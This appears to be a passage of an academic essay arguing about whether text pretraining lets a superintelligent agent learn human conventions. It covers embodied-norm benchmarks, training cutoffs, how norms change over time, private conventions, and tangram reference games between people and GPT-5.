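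Kim, Elli and Bedny found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found colour easiest to describe. They concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, instead of remembering descriptions. In a published reply, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that patterns in how people use words carry much of this information, even where nobody states it. Either explanation supports the pretraining claim, since a superintelligent agent should be good at inference and at finding patterns in text. Neither helps much with an arbitrary value such as the 469-millisecond gap in Danish, because an agent can't infer that number from the language in the way it can infer that a mammal probably has fur.

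Blind people are also not text-only learners. They can learn size and shape by touch, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out. They also take part in conversations from infancy, with people who react when they speak too soon. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to gesture for animals and for objects they could not handle. The two groups were equally likely to gesture for objects they could handle, such as a banana, which both might mime peeling. The evidence from blindness therefore shows that a learner can do without one sense, but leaves open whether a learner can do without all of them.

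The objection also confuses two parts of a bodily skill, physical ability and knowledge of convention. Balance, quick hearing and smooth movement, part of what Collins calls somatic knowledge, would be much the same under any convention, so a robot could learn them by practising on its own. It needs evidence about people only to learn where to stop and when to speak.

### Judging a scene from first-person video

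*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge physical situations, using short videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one video, a hiking partner has a boot stuck in mud, and the model has to choose what the camera wearer should do next. The five options include stepping into the mud to help and keeping a polite distance. The preferred answer is to move to dry ground first, so that the partner can use the wearer's body as an anchor. The model also has to pick the best justification.

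The test has 1,853 questions about matters such as personal space, politeness and coordination. People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%, while always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. On 200 questions whose answers five people had independently agreed on, Gemini scored 64.7%.

Most of these questions concern norms with a clear purpose, such as helping someone out of mud, rather than arbitrary conventions. The models also received only one frame per second and no sound, so they could not have detected a 200-millisecond pause. The test therefore measures judgement about physical situations and provides little evidence about timing or movement.

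Newer models still have trouble with such scenes. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 of the questions in which somebody other than the wearer was present, and it chose the right action 66.9% of the time. When they replaced "none of the above" with what another person in the scene was doing, its score fell to 32.4%. Replacing it with an action from an unrelated video lowered the score only to 62.6%, so the model was specifically prone to choosing the actions of other people in the scene.

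Jung and colleagues also built their own test, using photographs in which copying the people shown is always wrong. One shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, and Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% overall, while the one person who took a sample of the test scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or wait, but 50.9% when it had to do something. Copying works well for learning which side of a pavement to use, but it fails when a convention gives people different roles, as when one person steps aside in a corridor and the other walks on.

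### Missing norms or misread scenes

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the video. Giving GPT-4o five examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o perceived the scenes well enough to benefit from being reminded of, or taught, the relevant norms.

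For weaker models, perception seems to be the larger problem. InternVL 2.5 scored 15.1% with the videos and 32.7% with written descriptions of them. In *NormViz* (2026), which tested 21 models on images from 16 countries, one small model's group accuracy also rose, from 13.4% to 33.7%, when a description replaced the image. But in Rezaei and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did worse with descriptions than with the videos, scoring only 21.0%, perhaps because the descriptions omitted details visible in the videos.

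Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed with the benchmark's labels, which tended to give too little weight to safety and coordination. When pairs of *NoRA*'s own annotators worked independently on 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to take. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about a third of the questions on which five people had agreed, so disputed labels cannot explain the whole gap.

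A model can also know a norm and fail to notice that it applies. *NormAct* (2026) places models in simulated scenes where they can reach an ordinary goal while either following or ignoring an unstated norm, such as using a crosswalk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.3% of cases but complied with the norm in only 26.4%. They very probably knew what crosswalks are for. This is a failure of the fourth premise rather than of bodily skill, because the models gave high-level commands and the simulator handled the movement. *SocialCoAct* (2026) is meant for humanoid robots, but it does not test bodily skill either, because models choose among written options after seeing sampled frames and a transcript.

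### Training on video and audio

Developers can avoid many of these gaps by training on recordings as well as text. A recording of two Danes talking contains the pauses between their turns, and footage of a corridor shows who steps aside. A capable learner could extract distances and timings from such recordings, even for settings that no researcher has studied.

Recordings also distort behaviour, since actors rehearse their timing and editors cut out pauses. First-person footage of people walking is scarce. *EgoTraj* (2026), a collection that tracks where people walk and look outdoors, has 10.7 hours from 75 people, and the largest collection it lists for comparison has 300 hours. More of this footage may not be enough. When Jung and colleagues trained five models further on existing first-person data, their average score fell from 29.9% to 18.2%. Training on examples made for the task raised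 Qwen3.5 from 29.0% to 75.2%, so models can learn the ability from suitable examples.

A superintelligent agent might combine recordings with practice, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers combined a few observations with self-play. It could practise moving and speaking in simulation, and learn from the recordings what distances and pauses people expect. That seems a plausible way to satisfy the fourth premise for bodily conventions. But this argument supports training on human behaviour in general, and anyone who makes it accepts that text alone leaves out the distances and pauses nobody has written down, and much of the skill of using them.

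## Conventions newer than the training text

Recordings, like text, stop at some date. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. A model trained on everything written before that year would have learned that Swedes drive on the left. It might still have known about the planned switch, because the Swedish parliament had voted for it in 1963. But most conventions change without a vote, and people may not notice until the change is well under way.

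### The training cutoff

Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff, and release it with its weights fixed. They rarely make major updates to a released model, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), so its knowledge stays the same until a successor comes out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists cutoffs from June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. It found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

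A model can also have more than one cutoff. The pretraining text of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but the data for its later training extends to May 2026. *LLMLagBench* found signs of several partial cutoffs within single models, possibly one for each stage of training. Such a model might mention a recent event and still describe everyday life as it was some months earlier.

A model's knowledge is also less complete for the months just before its cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model: the end of its training data and the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about a given month for years, so in July 2025 most of what they would eventually write about that spring did not yet exist.

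### When old text outnumbers new

Even recently collected text is mostly old. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Dated Data* (2024), a 2023 Common Crawl collection contains many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016. In RedPajama, an open training collection, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the collection also included a direct copy of Wikipedia. Texts that follow an old convention can therefore outnumber those that follow its replacement for years.

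Suppose people in a city stood on the right of escalators for decades, then switched to the left two years before the cutoff. Of the 1,000 passages in the corpus that show which side people stand on, 50 reflect the new convention.

Suppose a city has switched from keeping right to keeping left, and the training text contains 950 passages describing the old convention and 50 describing the new one. A learner that ignores dates and matches frequencies will give the left a probability of 5%. A learner that assumes the city has always had one convention, and that one writer in ten gets it wrong, will do even worse. Each passage multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the side it describes, so this learner ends up with odds of 9⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the right and treats the 50 up-to-date passages as mistakes.

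Suppose the learner also knows when each passage was written. Sixty come from the last two years, and 50 of those describe people standing on the left. The same calculation on these sixty gives odds of 9⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of the left, and the other 940 passages show only what people used to do. Both figures are far too high because real writers copy one another's mistakes, but the learner that uses dates would still reach the right answer with much weaker evidence.

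The learner needs the right dates, though. Suppose it knows only when a crawler fetched each page, and the crawler fetched 440 of the older pages again in the last two years. The "recent" pile then holds 500 passages, of which only 10% show the new convention, so the learner again gets the wrong answer. A more capable reader could often work out a page's true age from the prices or phones it mentions. It would also recognise that "people used to stand on the right" is evidence for the left.

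A change just before the cutoff is harder to detect. Suppose there are only three passages from the final month, two for the left and one for the right. Together they favour the left by 9 to 1, but if the agent initially assigns a 1% chance to the city having recently switched, they raise it only to about 8%. A switch may attract more comment than this, because writers tend to mention exceptions, and people standing on the "wrong" side are exceptions until everyone has changed.

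To judge which conventions have changed since its training cutoff, the agent usually has only its general sense of how often conventions change. If each of a hundred conventions has a 2% chance of changing in a year, about six will have changed after three years, and the agent won't know which six. It can make an informed guess, because habits involving phones probably change faster than the side of the road people drive on.

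Current models make some use of dates. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models phrases such as "In 2015 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely shows where the model places the present. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was on average within about ten months of their training cutoff.

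The model families van Adrichem and colleagues tested included OLMo2, whose developers publish its training data. The most frequent year in its pretraining text was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, but the models' verb tenses implied a present between 2021 and 2024, so they had not simply taken the most common year for the current one. Yet when prompted to name the current year, the same models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016.

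*Set the Clock* (2024) found a similar problem with facts. Models tended to answer from earlier years even when their cutoff was recent. Those models are now old. Together, the two results suggest that models can learn more about dates than they use when answering. A superintelligent agent should be able to do what the second learner does on the escalators if the corpus contains enough recent passages.

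### How well models know what has changed

Eriksson's team directly tested models' knowledge of changes in norms in the supplement to the 90-society study. They compared their survey, which ran in 2023 and 2024, with one that Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003. The surveys shared 26 societies and 120 scenarios. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* that norms had loosened overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours.

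Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to estimate a society's average rating of a scenario today and the average rating people there would have given twenty years ago, "say, in year 2003". The difference between the two estimates is the model's estimate of the change. The table shows how often each model got the direction of change right and how closely its estimates correlated with the measured changes.

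| | Direction right, all 120 scenarios | Direction right, without headphones | Correlation, all 120 scenarios | Correlation, without headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 52% | 50% | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 46% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 50% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 65% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| **Always guessing "more permissive"** | 56% | 51% | – | – |

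Only Gemini did better than always guessing "more permissive", and its lead is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for its 65% score runs from 56% to 74%.

Ten of the scenarios concern listening to music on headphones, which became ordinary as people began to carry music players and then phones. Without these scenarios, the guessing rule's score falls from 56% to 51%, which implies that people came to accept headphones in practically all ten situations. The correlations for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also disappear, while GPT-5.4 had none even with the headphone scenarios. Gemini keeps much of its correlation, but it greatly underestimated the changes. Its estimates moved by 0.23 points per point of measured change with the headphone scenarios and by 0.08 without them.

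So two of the four models seem to have learned about one conspicuous change and little else. That change came with a new technology that people wrote about a great deal. The three later models' estimates of what had changed also differed, with correlations of only 0.19 to 0.49. Their estimates would probably have been more similar if their training text had contained an obvious trace of these changes.

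Both surveys took place within the period that the models' training text covers, so the cutoff does not explain the poor scores. The results do not show how well models would predict changes after their cutoff, which is presumably harder. The surveys also sampled different people, so some of the measured change may come from differences between the two groups. A slow drift in average ratings is probably harder to detect in text than a change in which side of an escalator people stand on.

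### Conventions about the agent itself

People cannot settle on conventions for dealing with an agent before it exists. They may have conventions for earlier systems, and the training text describes these and includes a century of stories about robots. This material gives the agent a prior, but it cannot show what people will come to expect of this particular agent.

In 2026, people had not settled on conventions even for the AI systems they already had. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company had placed in the group chats and shared documents of over 20 teams. They interviewed 17 of its users, mostly software engineers, and found that the norms between people and the agent "have yet to stabilize".

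Emoji reactions caused some of the trouble. People on these teams react to a message with an emoji to show that they have seen it or that somebody has dealt with it. When the agent added emojis, users had to work out whether they meant the same thing. One participant objected to the agent using emojis at all, while others found that a sociable agent helped people feel connected to it or trust it.

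The same behaviour could please one person and upset another. After an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking", it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback privately. He was impressed enough to share the message with the group. In another team, the agent privately objected to the language and mood of a colleague's sarcastic joke, which left one participant "freaked" out. People would also take time to explain something to a junior colleague, but lost patience when the agent needed the same help.

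*Cultural Compass* cites earlier evidence that people relax some expectations with AI systems, such as that favours will be returned, and that they may expect more deference from a machine than from a person. The size of these changes can vary between cultures. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes a "normative vacuum" in romantic relationships with chatbots, in which users wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity should apply to an AI partner.

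Where people have not settled on a convention, the agent has none to know, so these cases don't exactly refute the pretraining claim. But the agent still has to decide whether to react with an emoji, and once people settle on an answer, that convention will be newer than the agent's training text.

An AI system could read about the conventions people adopted for its predecessor, but those conventions might not apply to it. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues wondered whether the human rule against interrupting should apply to an agent that always has the right answer. If people accept interruptions from a very capable system but not from a mediocre one, even a perfect record of how they treated the mediocre one could mislead a superintelligent agent.

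The agent can also help create new conventions. If copies of it work with millions of people and always use a thumbs-up to mean "I have seen this" and never "I will do this", people will learn to read it that way. This requires consistency and some sense of what people will find natural, and pretraining can help with the second.

### Searching and retraining

A defender of the claim can reply that nobody would make a superintelligent agent rely on memory alone. It could search current text, or its developers could retrain it. *LLMLagBench* describes retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant documents before answering, as the usual remedy when a model doesn't know about recent events. For example, an agent that looked up Swedish traffic rules in October 1967 would have driven on the right.

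Search works only if the agent realises that it should check. *LLMLagBench* warns that a model may base health advice on outdated medical knowledge, with nothing in the question to suggest that it is out of date. The same risk applies to conventions, because someone who has stood on the right on escalators for years does not look up which side to stand on.

Telling a model the date does not solve this. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use instructions that gave a target year. It then named the year correctly in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7%. Among nine newer models from Google and Alibaba, the best got the tenses right for 53.3% of the years and the others for less than 40%. Verb tense is very different from social convention, but the experiment suggests that a model can state the date correctly and still not adjust everything that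 depends on it.

Search results also mix old and new information. The agent in the workplace study could search the team's files, but it treated them all as equally current and quoted outdated and speculative notes as settled fact. It once covered a document with comments about errors and inconsistencies, which took many developers away from their work that morning. Often the "contradictions" it found were differences between earlier and later versions. This was the first learner's mistake about the escalators, made with documents the agent had only just looked up. A superintelligent agent would presumably be better at recognising an old draft, but it would still need evidence in the file or its history.

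Retraining changes what a model has learned. In OLMo2, a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated collection of text moved the year implied by verb tense from 2021 to 2023 in one model and from 2022 to 2024 in another. Developers also retrain fairly often. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026. At that pace, a convention that people write about would start to appear in a new model's training text within about half a year, though at first in only a few passages.

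Search and retraining together give the agent most of what people have written down since the cutoff, probably including most changes that strangers need to know about, such as a new traffic rule. The agent learns these newer conventions from current text, so pretraining alone is not enough, though it supplies much of the skill the agent needs to find and understand that text.

Neither remedy works for a convention that is both new and unwritten. If the members of a team agreed over lunch last week that a thumbs-up means "I am dealing with this", the agent can't learn this by searching until somebody writes it down or uses it in a chat the agent can read. Until then, the agent has to watch the team or ask them.

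## Conventions of one person or a small group

A convention can be decades old and still not appear in any text if only two people follow it. A couple may ask each other "Is it late?" at parties to mean "I want to go home". A surgeon's glance at the anaesthetist may mean "I'm about to close" in one operating theatre and "check the pressure" in the next. "Soon" means today to one manager and some time this month to another. Kate tips over her pill bottle at night to show that she has taken a pill, a convention she shares only with her later self.

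Private conventions are the hardest cases for the claim's first premise, that human conventions leave traces in the corpus. People follow most of them in speech, gestures or private messages and have no reason to explain them to strangers, though some reach print in memoirs, published letters and leaked emails. If a hundred million couples each had ten private expressions, there would be a billion such expressions, and nearly all of them could have meant something else without changing the corpus.

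### The type and the instance

An agent can learn from text that couples develop private expressions, that surgical teams communicate by glances, and that managers use "soon" loosely. It could know a great deal about such conventions in general, but to act on one it has to know what a particular couple's expression, surgeon's glance or manager's "soon" means.

Knowing the type still helps, because it narrows the possibilities. Suppose the agent has read that surgeons use glances for eight purposes, all equally common, and the stage of the operation rules out six. The agent now needs one more bit of information to identify the purpose, instead of three. If it guessed, it would still be wrong half the time, which is far too often during surgery.

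Knowing a type of convention can also alert an agent that it doesn't know a particular person's rule. For example, a robot that knows people leave objects out of place as reminders can ask Kate why her bottle is on its side before moving it.

### How two people settle on a name

Psychologists study how private conventions form by having two people refer to the same odd objects repeatedly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students with a screen between them and gave each the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangrams, figures made of simple geometric pieces that look vaguely like people or animals. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the cards in a different order each time.

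First descriptions tend to be long and hesitant. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director who began by saying that a figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs". After a few rounds, a word or two is enough. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" shrinks to "martini" after three to six repetitions. People who missed the early rounds often can't understand the later messages, so even a leaked transcript may not help an agent if it covers only the end of the conversation.

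Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two partners produce each reference together. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, corrects it or asks for more. She can accept it simply by letting the conversation continue. Both try to keep their joint effort low. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this with a "literary model", in which a speaker refers to things as if writing for distant readers, who must identify each thing from a single description. Much of a language model's training text was written for distant readers, which may partly explain why models describe things so thoroughly.

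In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for the agreement the partners reach. *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes pacts as temporary, flexible agreements to view an object in a particular way. Some researchers call something a convention only if a whole community shares it, but the looser definition used here includes pacts.

Brennan and Clark found that people in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Two pairs that each picked at random from ten names would match equally often. An agent that knew exactly how popular each of those ten names was would still need about 3.3 bits of information to know which one a given pair used.

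Reasoning from the present situation can also give the wrong answer. In another of their experiments, as Hawkins and colleagues retell it, people said "the shoe" when only one shoe was in view, and switched to "the pennyloafer" when there were others. After the other shoes disappeared, many kept saying "the pennyloafer", though "the shoe" would have been enough. A newcomer couldn't explain that choice without knowing what had happened earlier.

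People don't assume a pact holds for everyone. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the matcher with a newcomer after six rounds, directors went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again. In a later study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, groups of eight played a drawing game in changing pairs. At first people started afresh with each partner, but after several changes they began with the drawings they had settled on earlier. The study had only four groups, but it shows how a pact might become a convention of the whole group.

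### What people mean and what this person means

Hawkins and colleagues explain these findings with a hierarchical model, in which a speaker has expectations about people in general and about each partner. Write Θ for what people in general mean by their words, φ for what one particular partner means by them, and *D* for what has passed between the speaker and that partner. The speaker revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

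P(φ, Θ | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last two factors are her starting point. P(Θ) covers her beliefs about people in general, and P(φ | Θ) is how likely a partner from that population is to use words in a given way. The remaining factor, P(*D* | φ), measures how well a given set of meanings would explain what this partner has said and done.

Suppose half of a company's managers use "soon" to mean today, and the other half use it to mean this week. A new assistant who knows this starts with even odds on which one her manager means. On Monday he asks for a report "soon", and on Tuesday morning he asks where it is. If 80% of the managers who mean today would do this, and 10% of those who mean this week would, the probability that he means today rises to about 89%. She learns nothing about what her next manager will mean, because she already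 knew that managers split evenly.

Θ also includes how much people differ. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of "espresso", which gets you roughly the same drink in any café in the United States. But a doctor shouldn't assume that a new patient understands "sclerotic aorta". A learner with an accurate Θ knows which words it can rely on with a stranger and which it should check.

Pretraining could give an agent a better Θ (knowledge of how conventions vary across people) than any human has, because the text comes from far more people than anyone could meet. It cannot supply φ (one person's conventions) for a manager if the corpus contains nothing by or about him. The agent would start work with an excellent idea of how much the meaning of "soon" varies, but it would have to find out from the manager what he means by it.

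The model also explains why messages get shorter. A speaker chooses the message with the highest value of

*U* = (1 − *w*) × log *L* − *w* × *c*,

where *L* is the probability that the listener picks the right object, *c* is the number of words, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the speaker minds the effort. In one simulation, a speaker wants her partner to pick a square instead of a circle. For each of two words, she thinks there is a 55% chance that her partner takes it to mean the square and a 45% chance that he takes it to mean the circle. A single word therefore has a 45% chance of misleading him. If she uses both words, there is only about a 20% chance that both mislead him. About half the time the words conflict, and he ignores them and guesses.

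The second word is worth the effort at first. As the listener keeps choosing correctly, the speaker becomes surer of each word, and eventually one is enough. Across many simulated conversations, the average message shrank from about 1.5 words to about one. If *w* were zero, the speaker would have no reason to drop the second word.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

A model with fixed weights can still learn a partner's meanings through in-context learning, which means adapting to what it sees during use. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 does this with people in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their first experiment kept data from 109 students, who each played with another student or with GPT-5. They also had GPT-5 play with a copy of itself.

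Each pair worked with the same ten tangrams for 50 rounds, split into five blocks that each covered every figure once. The partners took turns as director. In each round, the director described one figure and the matcher picked one, and then both saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice.

| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per message at the start | Words per message by the end |
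|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5** | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| **A person and GPT-5** | 54% | about 70% | – | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so they did not just understand each other from the start. They reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies formed real conventions during the game, though their messages were about nine times as long as people's.

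A simpler process could have produced some of this improvement. If a director repeats a long description almost word for word, the matcher can look up which figure it described last time and hardly needs to examine the shape. People also rely on such precedents, but a person is unlikely to remember 56 words about each of ten figures.

The mixed pairs improved too, but they ended below where the human pairs had started. Jones and colleagues also measured how much each description of a figure overlapped with the pair's previous one, dividing the number of words the two descriptions shared by the total number of different words in them. "Leaping dancer" and "dancer" would score 0.5. The overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 for human pairs, but from a similar level to only 0.30 for mixed pairs.

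In human pairs, about 68% of the descriptions of the figures were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% when GPT-5 played with a copy of itself. GPT-5 mostly described triangles and angles, sometimes with an analogy added. In most combinations of partners, directors reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself but showed no clear sign of doing it with a human matcher.

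In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. This largely removed the visible differences. Messages in the mixed pairs were about as short as those between people, 53% of descriptions were analogies, and GPT-5 reused what had worked. Its human partners took it for a person 59% of the time, so they did no better than guessing.

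The mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate than with the ordinary instructions, but stayed well below the human pairs in both accuracy and overlap. Many of the students were therefore failing to coordinate with a partner they believed to be human. That could make the problem worse in practice, since someone who thinks they are talking to a person may not expect to need extra explanation.

### When AI pairs fail too

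Another experiment from the same year seems to contradict the success of the AI pairs. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a director guide a matcher in putting photographs of 12 baskets in order. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.) Each pair did this four times, with the same partner directing throughout. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%, and when GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round.

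One human pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. GPT-5.2 sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or began to describe the baskets in the wrong order. As a matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description, where a person would have typed "got it".

Some members of both teams then worked together to find out why the results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of GPT-5.5. The models could still see the pictures from earlier rounds, which the first basket study had withheld because people couldn't look back at them either. Accuracy was high in every condition. The earlier decline may therefore have come partly from the missing pictures, since a person who can't look back at a basket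 can still remember it. The team had also corrected the software, which may explain some of the difference.

How much the models wrote depended on their instructions. When told to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 about 1,250. When told to shorten their descriptions from round to round, GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words and GPT-5.2 used 63% fewer. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 described each basket in under three words on average, with phrases such as "bunny red eye", and was still 97.5% accurate. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the instruction to shorten descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

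It is also uncertain whether AI pairs develop anything specific to the partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones, made by combining rounds from two different games about the same figure. Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording the partners shared were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, so much of its apparent agreement did not require a shared history.

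This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Two descriptions of that length will nearly always have something in common, so a real pair has almost no room to score higher. But GPT-5 also gained little from experience in the games. Its messages hardly got shorter, and it failed more often in later rounds.

### Why the mixed pairs fell behind

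One explanation is that writing long messages takes a model no effort, so it has no reason to shorten a description that works. In the hierarchical model's terms, its *w* is close to zero. This explanation fits the 56-word messages, but it can't explain the gap in accuracy, because the gap remained after the instructions had made GPT-5 brief.

A training experiment suggests that brevity has to be rewarded together with success. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 play simulated games as the speaker, with another model as the listener. Gemma wrote four descriptions of each picture, and the listener guessed from each one. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over any that were longer or had failed.

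The trained model then described pictures to people, who saw four at a time. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People responded 52% faster by the fourth time a photograph came up. When the researchers trained the model for success alone, its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they trained it for brevity alone and used another AI model as the listener, the listener's accuracy fell almost to chance.

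GPT-5 had instructions to be brief but no practice in finding out which short messages people understand. The trained Gemma model had practised this, though with a simulated listener. This could explain why Gemma did well with people and GPT-5 did not, but the two tasks were not closely comparable. Four pictures are easier to tell apart than ten, and Gemma was only ever the speaker, so it never had to understand a person's shorthand.

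Jones and colleagues favour another explanation, that people and models see the figures differently. A person and GPT-5 can both use analogies and still see different things in the same shape. If GPT-5 calls a figure "the leaping dancer" and its partner sees a man falling downstairs, shortening the name only removes detail that might have helped. Two copies of GPT-5 would tend to see the same thing in the figure.

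The basket study offers some support for this, because different AI models also coordinated badly with one another. When GPT-5.2 played with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy had fallen to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model directed. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25% to 33%. Zeng and colleagues ran each pairing at most twice, so the exact figures mean little, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to pairs of a person and an AI.

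Differences in how agents and people see shapes need not be permanent. For the tangram games, Vaduguru and colleagues first trained their model's vision on people's written descriptions of such figures, and trained the simulated listener on similar descriptions. Before the games began, both may therefore have learned what people tend to see in a tangram. A superintelligent agent that had read and seen enough could probably learn this too. After hearing someone describe two or three other shapes, it might predict that this person would see a dancer in the next one.

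Some of the failure may reflect how the researchers ran the models. GPT-5 played the tangram games with its reasoning set to low, and GPT-5.2 directed people with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-5 reasoned at length and could ask questions, and its pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, though with a different set of figures. None of the researchers paired a person with a model that reasoned at length. Nothing in these studies suggests a limit that would apply to a superintelligent agent, which might be better than people at forming new pacts.

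But the partners in all these games started without a shared history, so both could help create the convention. An agent that joins a surgical team or moves in with a couple has to learn conventions that others established years earlier.

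## Learning a missing convention by watching, trying and asking

People join surgical teams, marry into families and move abroad without knowing the local conventions, and most of them manage. A defender of the pretraining claim can therefore admit that the corpus lacks many conventions but argue that it is enough if the agent learns from it what conventions are like and how newcomers pick them up. Many novels and memoirs describe newcomers doing this, and the agent could have read most of those books.

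This is a good reply because it works the same way whether the missing convention is unstated, local, bodily, recent or private. But it also changes the claim, because an agent that still has to learn the convention on arrival can meet only the third standard of "enough", which is to notice its ignorance and learn before serious harm occurs.

### Two glances at an oven

Suppose a robot starts work in a bakery and sees a red cloth hanging on an oven door. It has read about many kitchens and can think of four things the cloth might mean: the oven is broken, somebody has claimed it, it needs cleaning, or its door is hot. For each meaning, the robot can roughly estimate how often a baker who needs an oven would use this one. Then it watches two bakers use the oven, one after the other.

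| | Prior from reading | Chance that a baker uses the oven | Probability after one baker uses it | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken** | 50% | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| **Claimed** | 30% | 10% | 27% | 6% |
| **Needs cleaning** | 15% | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| **Hot** | 5% | 90% | 41% | 82% |

The robot updates by Bayes' rule after each baker. For "hot", the first update multiplies 0.05 by 0.9 to get 0.045, then divides that by 0.11, the sum of the same products for all four rows.

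Two glances raised the probability of the meaning that initially seemed least likely from 5% to 82%. The robot got its list of meanings, its prior and its idea of how bakers behave from reading. Without these, it would have thousands of meanings to choose from, and two glances would hardly help. Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated driver combined planning and observation in a similar way.

### When the right answer is not on the list

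Now suppose the cloth marks the oven the bakery keeps free of nuts, and the robot hasn't thought of that meaning. One tray in five contains no nuts, so one baker in five uses this oven. Of the four meanings the robot is considering, "needs cleaning" fits best, because the robot expects one baker in five to use a dirty oven.

In a typical group of ten bakers, two use the oven and eight don't. Watching each group multiplies the robot's odds that the oven needs cleaning, rather than that someone has claimed it, by about 1.56. The robot is 82% sure that the oven needs cleaning after 50 bakers, 98% sure after 100, and 99.97% sure after 200. It wipes the oven and bakes a tray of almond biscuits in it.

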